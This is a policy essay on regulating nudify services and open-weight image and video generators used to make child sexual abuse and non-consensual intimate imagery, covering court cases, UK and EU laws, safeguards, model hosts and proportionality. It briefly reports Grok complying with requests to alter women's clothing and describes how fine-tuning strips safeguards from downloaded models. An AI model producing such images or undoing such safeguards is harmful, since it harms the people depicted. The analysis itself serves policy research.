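Nudify services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, look like a good target for enforcement because each one can serve a very large number of offenders. The FTC sent its dozen warning letters of May 2026 to such companies. It said that they appeared to offer victims no way to request the removal of images on their sites, but it made no formal finding. It did not object to the production of the images as such, so a company might answer the complaint by adding a removal form and carry on selling.

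Traffic to the services showed no decline before the letters. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading sites in October 2025, up 4 per cent in six months. The best-known, Clothoff, had 1.98 million visits that month, more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. The new criminal offence was already in force, but it punishes users who publish the images and evidently did not put many people off visiting the sites.

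The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers far more sites. It found 181, which together averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. In 2023 the research company Graphika counted 24 million visitors a month to 34 providers. The market has probably grown, but the two totals don't show by how much, because the later search was wider and included general face-swapping and image-editing tools that lacked safeguards. Someone who visited several sites may also be counted more than once. The newer figures end two months before the FTC's letters, so they can't show whether the letters worked.

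The institute also traced how people reached the ten most popular sites. Of 161 million visits over three months, 52.5 per cent were direct, where the visitor typed the address or used a bookmark. Search engines brought 25 per cent, links on other websites 16 per cent, social networks 3.6 per cent and display advertisements 2.7 per cent. Cutting off social networks and advertisements would therefore immediately remove only about 6 per cent of visits. The long-term effect could be larger, since some direct visitors must first have found the site another way.

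Large companies have often failed to use the control they have. Meta promised in June 2025 to act against the promotion of nudify apps, but Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 such tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September. In a separate sample of 85 sites, Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that Amazon and Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Withdrawing these services would disrupt most of the sites, at least until their operators found replacements.

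App store companies can make nudify apps much harder to find when they act. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found such apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores. By June, the same searches no longer returned them.

Payments are harder to block. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but send the money through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for card companies to recognise the seller. Others accept Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million visitors a month advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month to people who collect money through ordinary payment apps and pass it on.

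Britain's age-check law has also had little effect on these sites. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography in the UK have had to verify that visitors are adults. Of the 163 nudify sites that the institute could open from Britain in April 2026, only two verified age. Another 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were 18, and the other 100 asked nothing. Many operators use shared hosting and arrangements across several countries to avoid enforcement, so even a clear national law can reach very few of them.

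The clearest fall came after X restricted Grok in January 2026. The institute counted more than 428,000 posts from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them between late December and 11 January. About 33,000 came in February and 15,000 in March, and by then Grok appeared to have stopped complying. But some of the December pictures were still online in late March.

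### When no service is involved

A person who runs an open model at home doesn't need a nudify site, app store or payment company. If the pictures stay on that computer, no platform or company can remove or report them. This is the main weakness of downstream rules on imagery, and it is most serious for CSAM, because committed offenders avoid hosted services for this reason.

A criminal case from Wisconsin shows how such a person may be found. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), an opinion from the federal appeals court in Chicago, sets out the government's allegations. Prosecutors say that Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion on a personal laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and produced hundreds of sexual images of young children. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that a user had sent such images to a child in a private message and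 explained how he made them. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home. They found him through that report, which Meta could make only because the images were sent on Instagram, and not by detecting the model or the files.

The court's decision of 25 August 2026 also upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene images at home, which limits what prosecutors can do about such possession. The court held that the First Amendment protected the alleged conduct. The government had accepted that the images showed no actual child. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and transferring them to a minor remain.

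Three Supreme Court decisions led to this result. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed an exception for sexual images of real children, because making and circulating them harms those children. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) held that this reasoning does not extend to images made without any child. The images Anderegg allegedly had were obscene but wholly artificial, so the appeals court applied *Stanley*.

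The government argued that offenders could use artificial images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, and that banning them would shrink the market for real images. It also warned that investigators might become unable to tell real images from artificial ones. The appeals court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected all four arguments in 2002 (*United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026, full opinion reproduced by Law.co). The Supreme Court had left room for a ban if the government could show a much stronger link between such images and abuse, but the appeals court said the government had only repeated its earlier arguments. The judges' own review of research on whether viewing leads to offending was inconclusive.

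The ruling does not protect AI images of real children, and it creates no right to sell, send or receive obscene material. It binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, given how far the technology has advanced since 2002. The Supreme Court had still not clarified the law on 10 November, when Calvert (2026) called on it to do so in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. For now, the ruling is most likely to benefit people who keep wholly artificial images to themselves, who are also the people services are least able to detect.

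Supporters of weight restrictions can fairly point to this gap, but withholding new models does not close it either. The laptop in the Wisconsin case allegedly had a working image generator in 2023, which would have kept working even if every developer had stopped publishing weights the next day. A downstream rule can at least help identify such a person when he sends someone a picture, as the Instagram report did.

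This reply applies only to people who already have a model that does what they want. Withholding new models could still deny them a new ability, as it might once have done with video. Governments also have options between policing users and banning releases, such as imposing duties on model-hosting sites and banning generators built for abuse. These measures could make it harder for a newcomer to set up the kind of system Anderegg allegedly used.

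## Can rules on models stop short of banning release?

Some rules already do. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has prohibited image generators that readily produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images if their developers have not taken reasonable precautions. Other open releases remain lawful. Britain has passed a narrower law against models built for child sexual abuse images. Making such rules effective is harder, because the safeguards in a downloaded model only slow down someone who wants to remove them, and a model that one website deletes can reappear on another.

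### Models built for abuse

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or "facilitating" their creation. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which plainly includes a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent or connivance, the director is guilty too.

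British law already prohibited making, possessing and sharing AI-generated CSAM, but not the fine-tuned models that produce it. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train models on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the results for significant profits. One anonymous web page linked to models of 128 named victims. The new offence would let police charge a seller who never passed on an image, or a buyer whose computer holds the model but no pictures, though they would still have to find the computer. It would apply even if the images show no real child, unlike the American law on private possession that the Wisconsin case tested.

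Parliament has passed the offence, but it may not be in force yet. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, and only certain provisions began on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. Under the Act, the government chooses when the offence starts in England and Wales, while Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. In August the official text still marked the offence as not in force anywhere in the United Kingdom.

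The offence covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating the images, but not a general model that somebody could adapt for abuse. The factsheet states that it "will not criminalise AI developers". A person who fine-tunes a general model on abuse photographs commits the offence, but the company that released the model does not. Simester and von Hirsch draw a similar distinction between selling a car and selling a flamethrower.

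Purpose can be difficult to prove. Someone who fine-tunes a model on adult pornography can claim to have wanted only adult images, even if the model also produces convincing abuse images. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the training images, the advertisement or messages to buyers. The offence should work best against models named after a victim or advertised on an abuse forum.

Britain has parallel offences for nudify tools. In October 2026 the Home Office published police guidance on them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. Both sets of offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

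The EU is revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse along similar lines. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of abuse hotlines, reports that the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026. The revised directive would apply to AI systems "specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM", so it also seems not to cover general models. The EU still has to adopt it formally, and each member state must then write it into national law.

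### The EU's test for general image generators

The EU's change to the AI Act is broader. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds systems that generate CSAM or NCII to the Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

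A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two situations. One is that the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The other can apply to a general image generator, and it has two conditions, both of which must hold. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, "without requiring significant technical modification".
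- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

| | British offence | Revised EU directive | EU AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | CSAM | CSAM | CSAM and NCII |
| Covers models built for abuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covers general models that people can adapt? | No | Apparently not | Only if both conditions hold |
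| Status | Passed, but not in force in August 2026 | Provisionally agreed | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

How the rule applies depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Users of the first Stable Diffusion could switch off its filter, which is not a significant modification on any natural reading. A similar release today would therefore probably break the rule if it could make sexual images of celebrities. Fine-tuning a model on a few photographs of a classmate is a less clear case. It changes the weights, which seems significant, but free software has made it easy. A developer who removed sexual images from the training data has a better defence, because a user would have to teach the model something new. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to change what a model learns, not just add a filter.

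The Commission could settle some of this in guidelines. Comments on the draft are due by 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

It is also unclear how the ban applies to weights published on their own. The ban covers AI "systems", and under the AI Act a model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds a user interface, for example. A developer who publishes weights with ready-to-run software has probably supplied a system, but one who publishes only the weights might argue that they have not. The regulation's introductory recitals mention "open-source releases" as one way of distributing a system, so the legislators evidently expected the ban to apply to some of these releases.

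The NCII ban leaves out many degrading pictures. It covers realistic images, made without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexually explicit activity. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so many of the Grok images of women in bikinis would fall outside the ban. Its rule on use also applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional use. The ban therefore does little about offenders at home, and criminal law has to deal with them.

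### What a developer can build into the weights

The EU recitals list many possible safeguards, including cleaning data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Most work only while the developer runs the model. An open-weight developer can rely only on safeguards that are hard to separate from the weights and on steps it takes before release.

Filtering the training data is the most established of these. The comparison of Stable Diffusion versions suggests that it reduces sexual use, though by an uncertain amount. Kamachee and colleagues, citing Cretu and others (2025), say that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual content. They still favour filtering because somebody must then find suitable images and train the model on them before it can make such content.

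Unlearning, which removes an ability after training, is usually easy to reverse, but some newer methods are harder to undo. Abdalla and others (2025) reported image models that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images but could still learn from harmless ones. That resistance would probably stop a casual user but may not stop a determined one. Researchers have done most of this work on image models, not video.

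The difficulty for both safeguards is that one skilled person can remove them for everybody else. Suppose that F is the effort of fine-tuning a model for abuse, and D is the effort of finding a version that someone else has already fine-tuned. An offender who wants to save trouble faces a barrier of

min(F, D)

If a safeguard raises the time needed to adapt a model from 10 hours to 100, but people can still find an adapted model in 10 minutes, the barrier is still 10 minutes. The safeguard helps indirectly, since fewer people will put in 100 hours and there will be fewer adapted models to find. But developers' precautions will do much more good if the sites that host adapted models also remove the abusive ones, because those models will then take longer to find.

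Labelling AI-made images is less effective when a model's weights are open. EU law now requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. But Tse and colleagues point out that people can run open-weight models without any such marking, and that markings built into the weights don't reliably survive modification. An offender who wants a picture to pass as genuine has a strong reason to avoid these markings.

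### What ten video developers reported

Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular open video models had disclosed about preventing sexual misuse. They read the technical reports and licences, then wrote to all ten. Only the developers of CogVideoX sent a brief reply.

| Measure | Developers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 |
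| Unlearning or resistance to tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 of 10 |

Only three of the ten developers reported any technical safeguard. Alibaba claimed in one sentence that it had filtered Wan's data. The CogVideoX team said by email that it had filtered data and tested the model, but didn't describe how it did either. The report on Cosmos described tests for sexual content and CSAM in more detail. Writing a licence term is easier than building a safeguard, but a developer can hardly enforce the term against someone using a private copy.

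A developer may have taken steps to address CSAM even if the researchers found no mention of them. The researchers read only English-language reports, and some developers are based in countries where English is not the official language. A company may also prefer not to discuss CSAM in a technical report.

These disclosures don't show how well safeguards work either. Cosmos, which was carefully tested, accounted for 6 per cent of the results in the ordinary Reddit forums that the researchers searched, but only 0.1 per cent in the sexual ones. Mochi 1, whose developer reported nothing, had a similar pattern, at 4.4 and 0.2 per cent. Wan, whose developer, Alibaba, did report filtering, was one of the two models that dominated the sexual forums. In this small group, a model's quality and ease of use may matter more than any safeguard. Alibaba's filter may also have been weak, but the company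 disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

A duty to report would therefore be useful even before anyone agrees on which safeguards to require. If developers had to publish how they filtered data and how the model behaved after hostile fine-tuning, researchers could compare those reports with later misuse. Reporting would cost little compared with training a video model. Because sexual use is concentrated in so few models, the duty could be informative even if it covered only a few companies.

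Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should set their warning levels lower than developers of hosted ones, because they can't count on later controls to remove part of the risk. The same reasoning fits image generators, but the framework wouldn't apply to most of them because it covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, and its red lines concern dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Tse and colleagues kept the scope narrow to avoid burdening the rest of the open-weight community.

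### Testing for images that are illegal to make

A duty to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material conflicts with the law against making it. A developer who asks a model for such an image to test its safeguards may commit a crime if the model produces one. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a warning to the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for this reason.

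Britain's approach is to authorise testing through the Act, which lets ministers make regulations that give chosen organisations a defence, subject to strict conditions. The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the scheme also covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. An authorised organisation could also possess a seized abuse generator to study what it can do.

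Authorising testers has advantages over exempting anyone who claims to be testing, since an offender could make the same claim. But it may exclude the small teams and independent researchers who do much of the work on open models. If only a few organisations qualify, they will have to choose which of the many releases to examine.

In the EU, whether developers may test a system's compliance with the ban on CSAM generators depends partly on national law. The ban does not apply where national law provides a defence for acts that a person has a right to carry out, which can include compliance testing, according to the recitals. The recitals also call for safeguards that "demonstrably" prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A developer in a country without a clear defence might not be allowed to collect the evidence it needs to show that its safeguards work.

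Testing only the original version of an open-weight model is not enough, because offenders mostly use adapted versions. A proper test includes hostile fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking before it released gpt-oss. With CSAM, this raises much harder legal and ethical problems than prompting the model for an image, because fine-tuning needs examples to learn from. A developer could lawfully test how easily fine-tuning restores a model's ability to generate adult nudity and treat the result as a warning sign. This substitute is imperfect, but it would improve on what the ten video developers reported.

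### Sites that host models

Adapted models are easy to find mainly because a few websites collect them. In May 2025 one of these sites, Civitai, banned models designed to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media, which Kamachee and colleagues quote, called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography.

Members of the deepfake community had copied many of the models. They organised an effort to archive more than 5,000 and upload them again to Hugging Face, whose policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Some of the models depicted celebrities who were minors in the source material. Hugging Face was slow to remove them, and some stayed available for nearly five months despite several requests.

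The evidence doesn't establish that the ban failed completely, because nobody has published how many people downloaded the models before and after the move. A committed user would have followed the announcements to the new site, but a teenager who used to find models by browsing Civitai might not have known where to look. Evidence on piracy suggests that such obstacles put some people off. Still, the episode shows that one site's ban achieves much less if another large site doesn't enforce the same rule.

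Pressure from payment companies also has drawbacks as a form of regulation. It worked on Civitai because the site needed to take payments, but it would have less effect on a free archive. Payment companies don't have to explain their decisions in public or offer an appeal. Civitai's ban covered every model of a real person, including any that the person had agreed to.

British law will give hosts a clearer but limited duty. Under the new Act, a service that stores a user's file commits no offence if it didn't know the file was an abuse generator and removes it promptly after finding out. Removal after five months would be hard to call prompt. But because a host is liable only once it knows, the rule gives it no reason to look for such files. Australia's online safety standards, in effect since December 2024, treat model distribution platforms as a separate category with their own duties.

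Kamachee and colleagues want hosts to search for abusive models themselves. In May 2026 they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of such models and found more than 29,000 results. Many of these may be harmless, because a name doesn't establish what a model is for. At five minutes each, one reviewer could check them all in about 16 months. New models would take more work. Civitai has said that users trained 446,000 small adaptations on its site in 2024. Checking that many in a year would take about 20 full-time reviewers at the same rate. The five minutes are a guess, and innocent descriptions and sample pictures can mislead a reviewer. Even so, the estimate suggests that a large site could afford at least a basic check.

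Hosting rules can't stop people from exchanging models over private channels or BitTorrent. The rules mostly affect people who would use an abusive model if it were easy to find, probably including many of the teenagers who make deepfakes of classmates.

### Does liability amount to a ban?

Critics of rules on models argue that making developers liable for what other people do with a model would end open release in practice. The argument is sound if liability is strict, meaning that a developer pays for harm however careful it was. It is weaker if developers have only a duty of reasonable care, because a careful developer would then owe nothing.

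To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose that people would make 2,000 sexual deepfakes with a new model and that courts would award $20,000 for each. Suppose also that the developer could halve the number of deepfakes by spending $1 million to filter the training data and test the model.

| | No precautions | Filtering and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes that people make | 2,000 | 1,000 |
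| Developer's cost under strict liability | $40 million | $21 million |
| Developer's cost under a duty of reasonable care | $40 million | $1 million |

Under both rules the developer saves money by taking precautions. But under strict liability it still has to pay $21 million, which it can avoid only by not releasing the model. Charging the developer for the $20 million of harm its model does would be reasonable if it also collected the benefits. When a company gives weights away, though, most of the benefit goes to the people who use them, so the company might withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Strict liability would also charge it for deepfakes that offenders would have made with another model anyway.

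A duty of reasonable care stops short of a ban only if an open-weight developer can meet it. If a court decided that reasonable care includes monitoring users or shutting off a misused copy, the duty would in effect ban open-weight release. Arkansas's Act 827 leaves room for that reading because liability depends on whether the developer had "reasonable" safeguards. The EU rule has the same difficulty. Its binding text refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which no open-weight developer can promise once people start fine-tuning. Under the more lenient recitals, measures need only "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood, and corrections need only be reasonable given how the developer released the system. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law but not to override it, so the Commission's guidelines will matter a great deal to open-weight developers.

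Uncertainty could discourage releases even if the courts eventually choose the lenient reading. A large company may not want to risk a fine of 7 per cent of its turnover when the meaning of "reliably" is unsettled. The AI Act limits fines for small firms to the lower of €35 million and 7 per cent of turnover. A firm with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000, which would still be a heavy loss.

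Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by listing the steps that count as reasonable care. For an image or video model, the list could include removing known abuse images and sexual content from the training data, testing the model after hostile fine-tuning, publishing the results, and asking hosting sites to remove abusive adaptations. A developer could complete every step and still release the weights. However, some people would misuse the model anyway, and their victims would have no claim against the developer.

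Even a well-drafted duty will prevent some releases. A company that trained a video model on pornography and protected it only with a removable filter could not lawfully publish that version. It could still publish a version trained on filtered data, which a general ban on releasing weights would prohibit.

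## Is withholding weights a proportionate answer to widespread harms?

Banning the release of a general language model to prevent fraud would probably be disproportionate, because the ban would stop little fraud and other rules work better. There is a stronger case for banning the release of an unfiltered video model that offenders could use to make abuse imagery, especially if no comparable model is public yet. Even then, a ban on releasing the unfiltered version is easier to justify than a ban on releasing the model in any form.

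### The test in European law

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, which courts use to review the restrictions that legislatures and officials impose. The test has three steps:

- Suitability: the measure can contribute to a legitimate aim.
- Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well.
- Balance: the burden is not out of proportion to the benefit.

Judges apply these steps more strictly in some fields than in others. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of veterinary medicines challenged a European ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. They argued that the ban would create a black market, that better information would reassure consumers, and that the financial losses were excessive. The Court of Justice upheld the ban, because in farm policy it overturns only measures that are "manifestly inappropriate". In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the same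 court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. It reviewed the law strictly because the law seriously intruded on privacy.

Judges might see a ban on releasing weights as an ordinary product rule and defer to the legislature. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and scientific research, and a developer could argue that publishing a model involves both, so the ban needs stricter review. The Charter also protects children, so supporters of a ban aimed at child abuse imagery could appeal to rights too.

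### A language model and fraud

A ban on one language model might narrowly pass the suitability step, which requires only that a measure contribute to its aim. The contribution would be small, because fraudsters can use older open models or closed services. A ban on European developers alone would also leave foreign models available. According to Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of use among the top models on the routing service OpenRouter in 2026. Blocking those models too would make the ban more suitable but much more burdensome. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls a blanket US ban on Chinese open models "imprudent and short-sighted".

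The ban fails more clearly on necessity. Refund rules for banks and checks on email senders work whatever tool the fraudster uses, and they don't take a model away from anyone. A supporter could reply that adding the ban to these rules would prevent some extra fraud, but tightening the bank rules would probably prevent as much with less harm to honest users of AI.

### An unfiltered video model and abuse imagery

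An unfiltered model is one whose developer left sexual material in the training data. Withholding such a model is clearly suitable only if no equivalent is already public.

Necessity is harder to judge here than for fraud. Rules on websites and apps are less effective than withholding the weights because they don't reach a person who makes videos at home and keeps them there. Filtering the training data before release is more effective than such rules and leaves honest users with most of the model, but fine-tuning can reverse it, so it still protects potential victims less well than withholding does. On a strict reading, a complete ban therefore passes the necessity test, and the decision depends on weighing the harm it prevents against the benefits people lose.

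### What honest users would lose

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best estimate of what open language models are worth. It examines prices and usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models. In summer 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while open ones cost $0.23. Closed models still had about 80 per cent of the traffic.

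Their headline figure, $24.8 billion, is what users worldwide could have saved in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. It is a poor measure of what a ban would cost, because these users had not switched. It also excludes the cost of switching. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes Nagle as saying that a move to an open model will be costly in the short run.

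Nagle and Yue also estimated how much more users would spend if open models disappeared and each user moved to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. Spending would rise by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion. This loss of $350 million to $1.23 billion a year is much closer to the immediate cost of a ban on all open language models.

The true cost is probably higher. OpenRouter's records don't cover models that people run on their own machines, and the study left out image and video generators and fine-tuned models. It also used the current prices of closed models, which might rise without cheap competitors. Nagle and Yue think the value of open models as a source of shared knowledge and a base for fine-tuning could be larger than anything they measured. The open share of OpenRouter traffic has also grown. American Action Forum's *Rethinking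 the Open Source AI Debate* puts it at about 33 per cent by late 2025, and the Chinese share reported for 2026 suggests that it has risen further.

Much larger estimates exist, but they measure other things. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates that chatbots gave American adults $172 billion of value in 2026 beyond what they paid. Most of that comes from tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, which would remain available under a ban on open weights. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 per cent of national GDP in the long run, but acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight AI itself.

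Some benefits of open weights, such as privacy, independent research and stability, have no obvious price. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, so researchers can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version. CDT (2024), a US civil liberties group, found in interviews that frequent changes to closed models make it hard for companies to keep their own products stable.

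CDT also worries about concentrated power. If most employers screened applicants with the same closed model, a person it wrongly rejected could be shut out everywhere. A few companies would also decide what a widely used technology may say about politics or culture. Training a leading model still takes a very rich company, so open weights don't remove this danger, but they let other people modify the model.

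Some supporters of open weights have a commercial interest. Microsoft, for example, sells access to open models through its cloud, and its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that open weights let anyone build specialised tools around a model. Developers already build many such tools on closed models by paying for access, so the additional benefit of open weights is that no provider can change the model, raise the price or withdraw permission.

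### Is a ban to prevent fraud worth its cost?

Adapting the earlier formula for fraud to a single model gives the harm that a ban would avoid in a year:

harm avoided = total harm × AI share × open-weight share × this model's share × (1 − substitution)

For illustration, suppose that fraud costs $20 billion a year, close to the FBI's total for all internet crime. Suppose also that AI plays a part in 10 per cent of it, that a quarter of those cases involve open-weight models, and that a fifth of those involve the model in question. If 90 per cent of the fraud committed with that model would have happened anyway, the ban avoids

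$20 billion × 10% × 25% × 20% × 10% = $10 million

Only the first number comes from data.

Honest users can also switch to other models, which reduces what a ban would cost them. If this model provides a fifth of the savings that Nagle and Yue attribute to open models, its share is worth $70 million to $246 million a year. If users could recover 90 per cent of that by moving to another open model, the ban would cost them only $7 million to $25 million a year. That is about the same as the fraud avoided, although the comparison is rough because the fraud figure is for the United States and the savings figure is worldwide.

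Honest users would probably lose more than this, because an old model can write a scam email well enough, but a programmer or scientist often needs the improvement a new model brings. If honest users could recover only half the savings, they would lose $35 million to $123 million, not counting privacy, research or anything else the estimate leaves out.

The fraud figure could also be much too low. The FTC's highest estimate of American fraud losses is $195.9 billion. If AI contributed to half of that, open-weight models to 80 per cent of the AI share, and this model to a fifth of the open-weight share, and if half of the resulting fraud would have happened anyway, the ban would prevent $7.8 billion in losses. Nobody has shown that the problem is this bad, but the published data don't rule it out. The balance step alone therefore can't settle whether the ban is proportionate for fraud. The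 necessity step is more reliable, because rules on banks and email are less restrictive than a ban whichever figure is right.

### How improbable can a catastrophe be and still matter more?

Suppose that a model creates a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody uses it to kill a million people. If each life counts as $10 million and no other model could have done the job, withholding it avoids an expected harm of

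0.1% × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

This $10 billion is a thousand times the $10 million in the fraud example. The two would be equal if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were one in a million. If nobody who used the model for fraud had a substitute, withholding it would prevent $100 million of fraud. Even then, the two would be equal if the yearly chance of the catastrophe were one in 100,000.

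Substitution matters just as much for the catastrophe. A terrorist who can use another model makes withholding this one less useful, as the table shows, again with invented numbers:

| Chance that the attacker could use another model | Expected harm avoided at a yearly chance of 0.1% | Yearly chance at which it equals $10 million of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
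| 99% | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | $10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Catastrophic risk is therefore a much better reason to withhold a model than fraud is, as long as equivalent models are not already public. If they are, it may be only a slightly better reason.

The arithmetic also creates a problem for people who want to restrict models only for catastrophic risks. No safety test can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If a tiny chance is enough, an official could justify withholding almost any capable model on a guess. In *Pfizer* (2002), a European court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, imposed for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The court accepted that the science was uncertain, but said that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. A ban on weights would need to meet the same standard, with evidence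 such as tests showing that a model helps novices with the difficult parts of making a pathogen.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, estimates the catastrophic risk from open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt thinks releasing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

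Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks that open release would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt expects the rare worst cases to account for much of the harm.

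If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large, since they would have to raise GDP by around 0.1 to 1 per cent compared with releasing the same model in closed form.

Greenblatt calls the estimate "quite uncertain". It depends heavily on how many people are both willing and at least slightly competent to carry out a biological attack, and publicity about AI-assisted terrorism could increase that number. Greenblatt knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but they were not public. A commenter calculated that pandemics and epidemics have killed an average of 2.36 million people a year since 1900, adjusted to today's population. The estimate would raise that figure by about 4 per cent, and the commenter could not say whether that was too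 high or too low.

Greenblatt nevertheless did not recommend campaigning against such releases. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and judged that even a small reduction in it probably outweighed the lives lost. That conclusion depends on an estimate of takeover risk that many people would reject. Greenblatt also accepts that the benefit of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

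A ban to prevent biological attacks would have to pass the necessity step too. Greenblatt thinks stricter checks by the companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk from this class of model, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. These measures would weaken the case for withholding weights if governments adopted them. They might not be enough for more capable models, and Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall once models can greatly speed up AI research.

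### The first capable video model

Substitution may be much lower for the first capable model in a new medium than in the fraud example. Suppose, again for illustration, that in the year after a video model's release, offenders use AI to make sexual videos of 10,000 people. If 80 per cent of those cases involve open-weight models, and 60 per cent of the open-weight cases involve this model, then offenders use it to make videos of 4,800 people.

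If the model was the first of its kind, perhaps only 20 per cent of the 4,800 people would have been depicted anyway, so withholding it would spare 3,840. If a close equivalent was already public, the share might be 95 per cent, and withholding the model would spare 240. Withholding therefore spares 16 times as many people in the first case. That benefit would fall by about half if another developer released an equivalent after six months, which is a reason to apply any rule to all developers at once.

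Now suppose that filtering the training data would spare half of the 3,840 people and cost honest users $5 million, mainly because they could no longer make lawful sexual videos. Withholding the model altogether would spare the other half and cost honest users another $45 million:

| Step | People spared | Cost to honest users | Cost per person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only a filtered version | 1,920 | $5 million | about $2,600 |
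| Withhold the filtered version as well | 1,920 more | $45 million more | about $23,400 |

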